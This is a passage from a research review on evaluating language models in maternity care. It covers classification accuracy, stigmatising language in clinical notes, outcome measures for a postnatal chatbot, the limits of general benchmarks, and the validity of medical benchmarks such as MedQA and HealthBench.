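| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, two random examples | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, eight random examples | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Judging by the published figures, GPT-4o, when given only instructions, found nearly all of the 124 posts by mothers but also wrongly attributed about 90 of the other 236 to mothers. It would have put the share of posts by mothers at 59 per cent, when the true figure was 34 per cent. Sabri and colleagues had noticed in early trials that language models inferred motherhood from stereotypes, such as mentions of housework, and had told GPT-4o in the instructions not to do this.

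If researchers know a model's error rates from a hand-labelled sample, they can correct its estimate for the rest:

true share = (share the model labels − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

With a sensitivity of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.38, an observed 59 per cent is corrected to 34 per cent. This correction works only if the error rates are the same in both sets of posts. For example, a model that relied on stereotypes might make more mistakes about fathers who do most of the childcare, in which case a correction based on all parents would be wrong for them.

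Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and would probably agree with people more often. But whether a writer says she is a mother is a fairly simple question. It is harder to judge whether the staff listened to her, and people would presumably disagree with each other more about that.

Longer accounts can be analysed for how they portray the people involved. *Narrative Paths and Negotiation of Power in Birth Stories* (Antoniak, Mimno and Levy, 2019) used a computer to estimate how much power online birth stories give to each person in them. *A Computational Reading of a Birth Stories Community* (Antoniak, 2019) summarises the results: the women often portrayed themselves as having very little power, and the doula and midwife as having a lot. This finding is useful for understanding birth in general, and some of the results matched earlier studies in which people had read the stories. However,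 these estimates would be a poor measure of care at a particular hospital, because a woman may describe her midwife as powerful out of gratitude or resentment.

### Stigmatising language in maternity notes

Clinicians' notes contain evidence about their attitudes as well as their patients' illnesses. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, studied the notes of 18,646 patients admitted to give birth. Compared with White patients, Black patients had 22 per cent higher odds of having stigmatising language in their notes, and Hispanic patients had 10 per cent lower odds of having positive language. Because odds differ from probabilities, if half of White patients had stigmatising language in their notes (an invented figure), 22 per cent higher odds would mean that about 55 per cent of Black patients did.

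*Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* describes an analysis of the records of 18,897 patients at two US hospitals, looking for language that marginalised the patient, called them difficult, or presented decisions as the clinician's alone. Patients with any such language in their notes had 36 per cent higher odds of a caesarean despite being at low risk, and 68 per cent higher odds of heavy bleeding after the birth.

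These associations don't show that disrespect caused the complications. Staff may respond more slowly to a patient they dislike, but they also write more about a woman who bleeds heavily, so an unkind phrase has more chances to appear in her notes. The language is a better sign of how staff regard patients than of how much harm staff do.

Finding stigmatizing or positive language in clinical notes is itself a research problem. Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024) used natural language processing in *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*. In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026) tried searching for passages with similar meanings, which can in principle find phrases that a fixed word list would miss.

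### Whose experience is missing?

Some women don't return the questionnaire. In Sweden 78 per cent did, which is a good response rate. But suppose 10 per cent of those who answered felt ignored. The true share among all the women could be anywhere from 8 per cent (if none of the others did) to 30 per cent (if all of them did). The extremes are unlikely, but a woman who had a terrible time may well be less willing to fill in a form about it.

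Questionnaires about care also leave some women out. The postnatal survey in Ghana and Kenya reached 2,000 women, but only the 1,394 who had attended at least one postnatal visit could answer the questions about care. The main fact about the other 30 per cent is that they had no postnatal care. The Canadian survey recruited largely online, and 92.5 per cent of its respondents were White.

Questions that don't apply to a woman can inflate her score. Almost half of the women in the urban Kenyan sample did not want a companion during labour or delivery. The researchers gave them full marks on both questions, assuming that staff would have allowed a companion. This kept these women in the sample, but it can add up to 6 points out of 90 to a woman's score if staff would have refused her a companion.

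Text has the same gaps, and they are often worse. In *Indirect Identification of Psychosocial Risks from Natural Language*, Allen, Davis and Krishnamurti (2020) asked 309 pregnant women and new mothers to write short diary entries, then used the entries to predict their scores on the Edinburgh questionnaire. The entries predicted the scores almost as well as multiple-choice questions about mood and sleep did. But about 90 per cent of the writers were White, and the researchers had encouraged them to find somewhere quiet and private, which is hard for many people with a newborn. Birth stories and Reddit posts come only from women who chose to publish them.

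A hospital's notes cover nearly everyone who gives birth there, but clinicians decide what goes in them, and a clinician can be rude to a patient and still write polite notes. If a hospital started to judge its staff by the language in their notes, staff could improve their results by avoiding certain phrases, without treating anyone better.

### An outcome set for a postnatal chatbot

Suppose a clinic plans to offer new mothers a chatbot that answers questions about feeding, bleeding, sleep and mood for 12 weeks, alongside the usual midwife visits. Researchers will compare women who have the chatbot with similar women who don't. They need to choose a few outcomes and decide how large a difference in each would matter.

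Researchers commonly choose that difference in one of two ways. Some compare scores with answers to a simpler question, as with the 11 points that separate satisfied from dissatisfied women in Kenya. Others use a fraction of the standard deviation, often a half, which Dencker and colleagues count as the start of a "moderate" effect. Neither method establishes what difference women would consider worthwhile, so the thresholds below are illustrative, and researchers should discuss them with new mothers before the study begins.

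| Outcome | Instrument | Time after birth | Difference that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in getting care for urgent symptoms | New questions about warning signs and what she did, checked against hospital records | 6 weeks | 2 percentage points more women with a delay (a harm) |
| Depression | Two-question PHQ-2, then the Edinburgh questionnaire if positive | 6 weeks and 6 months | 3 percentage points fewer women above the cut-off |
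| Confidence with breastfeeding, among women who want to breastfeed | ICHOM's single question | 6 weeks | 10 percentage points more women "confident" or "very confident" |
| Help for incontinence | ICHOM's screening question, plus whether she has had help | 6 months | 10 percentage points more of the affected women have had help |
| Communication in all her postnatal care | The 13 communication and autonomy questions of the postnatal scale | 6 weeks | 11 points out of 100 |
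| Autonomy with the midwife | Mother's Autonomy in Decision Making scale | 6 weeks | A fall of 4 points (a harm) |

Evaluations need new questions about whether patients with urgent symptoms reached hospital in time, because the obvious existing measure could mislead. ICHOM counts readmission to hospital within 42 days as a complication, so a chatbot that correctly sent a woman with pre-eclampsia to hospital could make the results look worse.

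Incontinence is on the list because a chatbot might be particularly useful for it, as some women might find it easier to ask one than to ask a person. Nijagal and colleagues cite evidence that up to 31 per cent of women have incontinence six months after birth, and that many never tell anyone.

The communication questions concern all of a woman's care, including the midwife's visits. If they covered only the chatbot, researchers would not notice if midwives began cutting visits short because of it. The standard deviation for this part of the scale is about 21 points. Half of that, roughly 11 points, is about how much a woman's score rises if four of her 13 answers improve by one step each. The scale comes from Ghana and Kenya, so researchers elsewhere would have to test it with local women first.

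For autonomy, it is more useful to test for a decline than for an improvement, because midwives' patients in Canada already had a median score of 40 out of 42. Women could also complete the scale a second time with "chatbot" in the blank for the care provider. *Women's view on shared decision making and autonomy in childbirth* took a similar approach in Belgium, where women often see both a midwife and an obstetrician, and had them answer once for each. But "My chatbot respected that choice" may mean little to a new mother, so interviews would have to establish how women understand it.

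The questionnaires should not come from the midwife or the chatbot, so that women can answer frankly. A box for free comments would show what the questions have missed.

The outcomes also require studies of very different sizes. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of women needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 16 × variance ÷ difference²

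Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in communication requires about 64 women per group. Detecting a rise in delayed care from 2 to 4 per cent requires nearly 1,200 per group, because the variance is about 0.03 × 0.97 and the difference is 0.02. A pilot with 130 women could therefore show that the chatbot improved communication but give almost no information about whether it delayed urgent care.

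## How can a claim of generality hide what was evaluated?

A statement such as "this model performs at expert level in medicine" leaves out which patients, tasks and answers the developer tested. Readers tend to assume that it covers whatever use they have in mind. A midwife may think the model can answer her patients' questions, and a hospital manager may think it can write discharge letters. The developer may not have tested either use, though the model may well be capable of both.

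Antoniak and colleagues raised this problem in passing, while recommending an "expansive view" of the outcomes worth supporting. They did not mean that one model should be capable of every task, and thought such generality might even be a weakness of current language models. They drew on a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, which sets out the argument in full.

A health service can care about many outcomes without wanting one model for everything. A maternity service, for example, could use one small tool to flag records that suggest depression, another to translate leaflets and a third to sort women's comments about their care, and test each on its own task.

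### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues took their title from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They think benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" have the same fault. Their argument has roughly five steps:

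1. Any benchmark consists of particular examples and a particular scoring rule.
2. Researchers chose the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks largely for convenience, without a theory of the ability in question.
3. The examples come from particular places, languages and people.
4. A high score therefore shows that a model does well on those tasks and examples, and is much weaker evidence about the ability as a whole.
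5. Researchers and companies nevertheless cite such scores as evidence of general ability.

One of their two main cases is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. One of its creators called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose, and range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images whose origin researchers could analyse came from the United States, and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. Other researchers found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

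The other case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and got 30 proposals. They narrowed these down mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English and involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation. That would be a serious gap in a clinic, where notes often contain phrases like "no thoughts of self-harm".

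Their example of the last step is Microsoft's announcement in January 2021 that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks that is the harder successor to GLUE. Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The evidence for steps 2, 3 and 5 is good, at least for these two benchmarks. Step 4 is more open to dispute, because every test is finite. A driving examiner watches a learner on a few local roads and licenses her to drive on all the others, which is reasonable because long experience shows that people who pass can mostly cope elsewhere. Whether a language model's success on some tasks predicts its success on others as dependably is an empirical question that Raji and colleagues did not investigate. They accept that GLUE can show whether a model performs well across the tasks in the benchmark.

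"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that even a larger benchmark could not cover every ability that a claim of generality implies. It recommends returning to tests of well-defined tasks, the original purpose of the common-task method, and using other methods to investigate broader abilities.

### A narrow claim and a general one

Zhang and colleagues' model estimates whether a woman who gave birth at one of two Chinese hospitals will score 9 or more on the Edinburgh questionnaire six weeks later. This claim includes a population, a label and a time span. Anyone with suitable data from a third hospital can check it. A midwife in Leeds can also see that nobody has tested the model on women like her patients.

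Research on narrow models can be vague too, and many of the papers that Alkhateeb and colleagues reviewed did not say when the researchers had measured depression. Readers can notice that omission because a prediction obviously needs a date, but it is harder to notice what is missing from a claim of "expert level in medicine".

A general claim is also harder to refute. Suppose a chatbot misses signs of pre-eclampsia in a message written in Somali. Someone defending the claim could reply that the claim was about medical knowledge, not translation, or that a better prompt would have worked. Both replies might be true. But if every failure can be explained this way, it is unclear what result would count against the claim.

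### Averages

Developers often support a general claim with an average across many tests. Suppose two chatbots take the same five tests, and each score is the percentage of cases handled correctly (all the figures are invented):

| Task | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a visit | 90 | 80 |
| Translating a leaflet | 90 | 80 |
| Drafting a letter to a doctor | 90 | 80 |
| Answering questions about breastfeeding | 90 | 80 |
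| Recognising symptoms that need urgent care | 40 | 80 |
| **Average** | **80** | **80** |

The averages are identical, but chatbot A misses most of the emergencies.

Weighting each task by how often it comes up makes things worse here, because a rare task then counts for little in the average even when it matters most. If 4 per cent of requests involve urgent symptoms and the other four tasks are equally common, chatbot A handles 88 per cent of requests correctly and chatbot B only 80 per cent. Yet out of 1,000 requests, 40 of them urgent, A misses 24 emergencies and B misses 8.

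The same score can also be good enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that you might want 99 per cent or more for a mushroom you intend to eat. Chatbot B's 80 per cent may be acceptable for letters that a midwife checks before sending. With urgent symptoms, B would miss one emergency in five, so it is not safe either.

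An average can hide differences between patients as well as between tasks. A chatbot that is right 92 per cent of the time for English speakers and 60 per cent for everyone else will score 90 per cent overall if 94 per cent of the test messages are in English. Raji and colleagues mention commercial facial recognition as a real case where overall scores hid much worse performance for some groups.

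An evaluator can also measure generality as breadth, by counting the tasks on which a model reaches an acceptable standard. With a pass mark of 75, chatbot A passes four tasks and B passes all five. If the pass mark rises to 85, A still passes four but B passes none. The count also depends on how the evaluator divides the work into tasks. If headaches, bleeding and fever had been tested separately, A might have failed three tasks out of seven instead of one out of five.

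Breadth is still a more useful measure than an average if the evaluator publishes the list of tasks and sets each pass mark according to how much harm a mistake would do. On its own, the statement that a model "passed 46 of 50 medical tasks" has much the same problem as an average, because the four failures might include the one task a clinic needs.

### Untested uses

Even a complete table of scores covers only the uses that somebody tested. If a model is meant to perform five tasks for three kinds of user (midwives, mothers and relatives) in four languages, there are 60 combinations to test. A study in which midwives try all five tasks in English covers five of them.

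*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* compared what people hoped such models would do with what researchers had tested. A foundation model is one that developers train on a large, mostly unlabelled dataset and can then adapt to many tasks. The survey found 84 clinical ones published before March 2023, of which 50 worked with text and 34 with patients' medical histories, mostly in the form of codes. It listed six advantages that such models were supposed to have over older ones:

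- more accurate predictions
- less need for labelled data
- simpler and cheaper deployment
- entirely new clinical uses
- the ability to combine different kinds of data, such as notes and scans
- easier interaction, through requests in ordinary language.

The survey then reviewed the tests in each model's original paper. Almost all the text models had evidence of more accurate predictions, but there was little evidence for any of the other five advantages. The evidence was slightly better for the models for medical histories, a fair number of which had also been shown to need less labelled data. A hospital that wanted one model to serve many departments cheaply would have found almost nothing about cost in these papers, although they reported plenty of accuracy scores.

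About half of the text models had not been tested on clinical text. Their developers had used biomedical publications instead, which contain few of the abbreviations and half-sentences found in a midwife's notes. The survey gives the example of a model that precisely picks out names and terms in 2,000 discharge notes from one database. That result is very different from evidence that a whole health system should use the model to identify patients at risk of suicide.

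A lack of testing doesn't show that a model would fail. The survey is also old for this field, and it left out general models such as ChatGPT, partly because they tended to do worse than specialised models on clinical tasks at the time. General models have improved a lot since then, so the survey's counts are a poor guide to current practice. Its method is still useful because anyone can list the benefits claimed for a new model and check whether each has been tested.

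The survey's suggestion to measure accuracy among the patients ranked highest would also make accuracy scores more informative, because a nursing team may be able to act on only a handful of predictions a day. For a midwife with time for ten extra visits a week, the relevant score is how many of the ten highest-ranked women need one.

### The model and the product

A chatbot is a product, and a language model is only one part of it. Antoniak and colleagues, for example, tested a chatbot with their own interface built around GPT-3.5. They explain that they wanted to demonstrate a capable chatbot rather than create a reproducible system, and that an open model would otherwise have been preferable. They warn that their results may not be replicable because the model is regularly updated.

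A chatbot in a clinic is likely to have parts besides the language model. The company may add hidden instructions, a collection of documents for the model to search, a filter that blocks unsafe replies and a memory of earlier conversations. The company can change any of these, or replace the model itself, without changing the product's name, so a test score applies only to the combination of parts in use on the date of the test.

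*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites several studies in which seemingly trivial changes, such as paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, made a large difference to benchmark scores. A new paragraph of hidden instructions could plausibly sometimes do the same. It could also improve performance, in which case the old score would understate how well the product performs.

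A hospital could repeat its test after each update, but the amount of work depends on the kind of task. Under the same rule of thumb as for the postnatal chatbot, detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent correct takes about 700 replies from each version. That is easy if a computer can score the replies, but a midwife spending three minutes on each would need 35 hours per version. Reusing the same questions would reduce the number of replies needed, but somebody would still have to read the new ones.

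Single-task models are easier to track because a hospital can run the same version for years. Their scores also go out of date, but mainly because the patients change and staff keep records differently.

### Predicting performance on new tasks

Defenders of general evaluation can reasonably reply that models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. If that pattern is reliable, evaluators don't need to test all 60 combinations, just as a driving examiner doesn't need to test a learner on every road.

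The most ambitious attempt to make such predictions is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They describe every question by what it demands of whoever answers it, in four steps:

1. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, each running from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.
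2. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales.
3. They gave the questions to 15 language models and measured how each model's success fell as each demand rose.
4. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from the ratings whether the model would answer a new question correctly.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the questions and had five people rate questions as a check. GPT-4o's agreement with the five people's consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

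A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is less likely to have some other cause. In simplified form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−*k* × (ability − demand))]

Here *k* is how sharply success falls as demand rises. In an invented example, a model with an ability of 4 and a *k* of 1.5 succeeds on about 95 per cent of questions at demand level 2, 50 per cent at level 4 and 18 per cent at level 5. Adding hard questions to a benchmark lowers a model's average score, but it shouldn't change this estimate of its ability much.

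Differences between benchmarks help to explain some contradictory claims about reasoning. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K and 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks were introduced as tests of mathematical reasoning. The OlymMATH questions demand much more reasoning. Someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model reasons very well or hardly at all, depending on which score it was.

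Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check what benchmarks measure. They looked for a wide range of difficulty on the abilities a benchmark was supposed to test, and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculations, and GPT-4o scored 88 per cent on it. By these criteria, it mainly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a passage of text. That verdict is slightly harsh, since extracting patient details was one of the benchmark's stated aims, but the score is clearly not a pure measure of calculation skill.

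### How good are the predictions?

The table gives the AUROC of Zhou and colleagues' predictor and two alternatives. Here AUROC measures how well each ranks the questions a model got right above those it got wrong. The figures are averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Where the new questions came from | Demand ratings | Language model trained to predict success | Predictor based on word meanings |
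|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks already seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Entire benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The last row is the most relevant to a clinic considering a new use. The demand ratings did best there, scoring 0.75, which is well above chance. A model's average accuracy would score only 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability of success. But if we pair each question the model got right with each one it got wrong, a predictor that scores 0.75 still ranks a quarter of those pairs in the wrong order.

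Predicted and actual success rates differed by only about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. The method is therefore better at estimating how many questions a model will get right than at identifying which ones.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research the company helped produce, gives a more favourable figure of about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and describes the method as working even on unfamiliar tasks. The figure is probably the AUROC for familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for the Llama model.

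Stronger models were not always easier to predict. In the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, which has the same title as the published paper, predictions for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, had an AUROC of only 0.71 on new benchmarks. They suspect that this is partly because the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions. That is a bigger problem now, because current models are much stronger than o1 and would presumably fail even fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues expect to have to extend the scales upwards.

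### Why scores go together

*Quantifying construct validity* explains that larger language models do better on almost everything, so scores on different tasks correlate, and a "general ability" calculated from many models' scores may be largely a measure of their size.

A clinic choosing a language model is often comparing only large, recent ones. A correlation across models of every size doesn't show which of these is better with frightened patients. Similarly, reading scores and long-jump distances are correlated across a whole primary school because both improve with age, but within one class, a child's reading score is probably a poor guide to how far she can jump.

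The thesis compares and combines two existing ways to estimate language models' abilities from test scores. Factor models, which come from research on human intelligence, treat scores as imperfect signs of a few underlying abilities, but they leave out the language model's size. Scaling laws predict performance from size, but the versions used to estimate abilities leave out measurement error. In the combined model, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the factor model did, and it predicted scores on left-out tasks more accurately than the scaling-law model.

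This is a reason for measuring general abilities, since there seems to be something to measure beyond the individual benchmarks. It also means raw correlations are a poor way to measure it.

The thesis makes another argument for optimism, which is that many flawed benchmarks can together provide a good estimate, because their errors tend to cancel out. That is true of errors that are independent of one another. If each benchmark's random error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 16 benchmarks has one of only 2 points. But suppose that all 16 use multiple-choice questions, and that this format makes models look 10 points better than they are in conversation. The average will then be 10 points too high as well, and adding more multiple-choice benchmarks won't help. (The figures are invented.)

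### When is a prediction enough?

Predictions from general scores are good enough for deciding which models to test first. They can also support a low-risk use that closely resembles one already tested. Suppose a hospital has found that a model summarises cardiology notes well and wants to use it for maternity notes. The input and the task are similar, and the midwife who wrote the notes will read the summary and can correct it. It seems reasonable to predict that the model will do well, check about a hundred local summaries, and start using it.

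The same leap would be much less reasonable for a chatbot that advises new mothers at night, partly because existing benchmarks hardly test the abilities it needs. Zhou and colleagues have a scale for understanding what other people believe, want and feel, but most of the benchmarks they used did not require this understanding. Only about 300 questions contributed to the results on that scale, and they advise caution in interpreting them. Medical knowledge shares a scale with law, education, business, agriculture and engineering, so a model could score well on it and still be weak in obstetrics.

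Another limit is that Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will answer a written question correctly, not whether it will help a patient. A woman with pre-eclampsia may tell a chatbot about her headache but not her blurred vision. To help her, the chatbot has to ask about other symptoms, and she has to believe its advice and get to hospital.

Small errors in a prediction matter more when failures are dangerous. Suppose a model's predicted success rate on urgent messages is 95 per cent, and the prediction is off by 4 percentage points, the average error for new benchmarks. The true failure rate could then be 1 or 9 per cent. Either rate might be tolerable for drafting letters, but with urgent messages the model would miss 10 emergencies in every thousand at the lower rate and 90 at the higher.

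To evaluate broad abilities, Raji and colleagues recommend sets of test cases that systematically cover a problem, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and separate results for different groups of people. For the woman with the headache, an evaluator could write versions of her message in which she mentions her blurred vision first, last or only when asked, and others in which she apologises for bothering anyone or writes in Somali. Testing the chatbot on a few hundred such messages would show fairly directly whether it recognises this emergency, but would not establish that it is good at medicine.

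## What do scores on medical benchmarks show about care?

High scores show that a model knows a lot of medicine and can apply it when someone has already described the patient clearly. They are weaker evidence of how well it handles hospital records, and weaker still of whether a worried person who consults it will make the right decision. Some newer benchmarks are closer to care because they score whole replies against checklists written by doctors, but they still measure the quality of the text rather than what happens to the patient.

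The most widely used medical benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* that Google's Flan-PaLM answered 67.6 per cent of them correctly, beating the previous record by 17 percentage points. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin got the first perfect score in September 2026. The exam can no longer separate the best models, so what a perfect score implies about care matters more.

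In 2023, Flan-PaLM scored well on medical exam questions but often gave poor answers to health questions from the public. Clinicians judged that only 61.9 per cent of its longer answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and that 29.7 per cent could lead to harm. After Singhal and colleagues adapted the model using a few examples of good answers, these figures improved to 92.6 and 5.9 per cent, almost the same as for answers that clinicians had written. The test was small (140 questions, with one clinician rating each answer), but such a large improvement from a few examples suggests that the earlier problems had more to do with how the model answered than with a lack of knowledge.

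### Criterion, content and construct evidence

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that people who build medical benchmarks should check them with the methods psychologists use for questionnaires. They illustrate the kinds of evidence for validity with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s.

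Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with an outside result that people have reason to trust. For the Beck questionnaire this could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and for an exam benchmark it could be how often a model correctly diagnoses real patients.

Content evidence is about how much of a subject a test's questions cover. In 1982 a researcher compared the Beck questionnaire with the nine official criteria then used for depression. The questionnaire covered six well and two (changes in sleep and eating) only partly, and it left out agitation.

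Construct evidence, which includes checks of convergent and discriminant validity, concerns why scores differ. If MedQA measures skill in diagnosis, models that are better at diagnosing patients should get higher scores.

A test can do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. For example, a questionnaire only about sleep might predict diagnoses of depression fairly well but fail to cover most of the illness. Psychologists now usually treat all these kinds of evidence as bearing on construct validity in a broad sense.

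### Exam questions and hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues looked for criterion evidence for MedQA in the records of a large academic medical centre:

1. They took the correct answer to each exam question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis.
2. They found ten doctors' notes in which that drug or diagnosis appeared under "Assessment and Plan", where the doctor writes what seems to be wrong and what to do about it.
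3. They tested seven models on the exam questions and on the matching hospital cases.
4. For each model they calculated alpha, the chance of being right on a real case given a right answer to the matched exam question. (This is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha.)

If the exam predicted performance perfectly, alpha would be close to 1. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and does not come from the paper. The calculation assumes that every question counts equally, which makes accuracy on real cases an average of alpha and the accuracy on cases whose exam question the model got wrong.

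| Model | Exam accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | Alpha | Accuracy on real cases after a wrong exam answer (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
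| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

All seven models did worse on real cases than on the exam. Even Llama 3, which had the highest alpha, was wrong on 44 per cent of the cases that matched questions it had answered correctly. One likely reason is that only the exam lists possible answers. Accuracy on MedQA also fell as the number of options rose.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on the exam does not strongly predict a right answer on a similar case, because alpha is little higher than overall accuracy on real cases. That comparison understates how well the exam predicts this, since the overall figure already includes the questions that the model got right. Alpha is only slightly higher than the figure in the last column for GPT-4 and Chimera Llama, but considerably higher for the other five models. For those five, the exam results gave some indication of which topics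 the models could handle.

The exam ranking gave almost no indication of which model was best. The rank correlation between the two sets of accuracy scores is about zero, though seven models are too few to establish much. The paper's text ranks GPT-4 first on the exam, but its table lists a higher score for PMY MedLlama.

GPT-4's result is particularly hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer on the hospital notes. To take a hypothetical figure, if it had answered only half of them and the missing answers counted as errors, a score of 28 per cent overall would mean it was right in 56 per cent of the cases it attempted. The missing answers would still matter to a hospital, but fixing a model that doesn't respond is different from fixing one that lacks knowledge.

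The matching is uncertain too, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. They matched cases by the answer rather than by the patient's situation. Suppose the answer to an exam question about high blood pressure in pregnancy is labetalol. Doctors also give labetalol to people who aren't pregnant, so some of the ten notes could be about elderly men. A model might fail on those notes without being weak in obstetrics.

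To gather content evidence, the researchers compared the medical concepts in the exam questions with those in the notes. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its patient descriptions also included only the details needed to reach the answer, whereas real notes contain a lot that is irrelevant.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better on both parts. The method is more useful than the scores. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could test public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each one predicts, without patients' notes having to leave the hospital.

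### Reviews of existing benchmarks

Many other benchmarks resemble MedQA. Fewer than 10 per cent of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2 per cent reused human exams or other existing material. Reused material can have hidden limits. For example, a maths exam that students take without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

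Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which matters when models have similar scores. If one model gets 90 per cent of 300 questions right and another gets 87 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be chance.

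*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84 to 90 per cent on the knowledge tests and 45 to 69 per cent on the practice tests. The review concludes that exam scores are misleading proxies for readiness to treat patients.

The conclusion is probably right, but the two ranges are poor evidence for it. They come from different tests with different scoring rules, and 60 per cent of the points on a checklist is not comparable to 60 per cent of questions right. Some classifications are also odd, such as the inclusion of MedQA-SWE, a set of questions from the Swedish licensing exam, in the practice group. The review's counts of papers read and excluded would leave 51, not 39. The review cites a better comparison, which keeps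 the medical problem similar and changes the format. Diagnostic accuracy was 82 per cent when models read a written case and 62.7 per cent when they had to get the information through a conversation.

Scores on practice tests can also rise quickly. The review reports a best score of 69.67 per cent on MedAgentBench, in which a model carries out 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. By August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 had reached 95.9 per cent, according to the Russian news report *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска обошел GPT-5.6 Sol и всех остальных конкурентов* (Jin, 2026). At least on this test, most of the gap was due to the limitations of earlier models.

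### Scoring a reply with a rubric

Exact matching doesn't suit conversations, so some benchmarks use a rubric, which is a list of what a good reply should and shouldn't contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, helped develop the criteria. The model under test writes the next reply, and a second model checks whether it meets each criterion.

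Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections might earn 7, while advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one might lose 8. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the highest possible total:

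score = points for criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

Suppose a woman writes six weeks after giving birth that she cries every day and can't sleep even when the baby does. An invented rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about thoughts of harming herself or the baby | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Explains that this could be depression, which is treatable | 7 | 7 | – | 7 |
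| Advises her to contact her midwife or doctor this week | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Uses plain, kind language | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests a practical way to get more rest | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Says that the feeling will pass without help | −8 | – | – | −8 |
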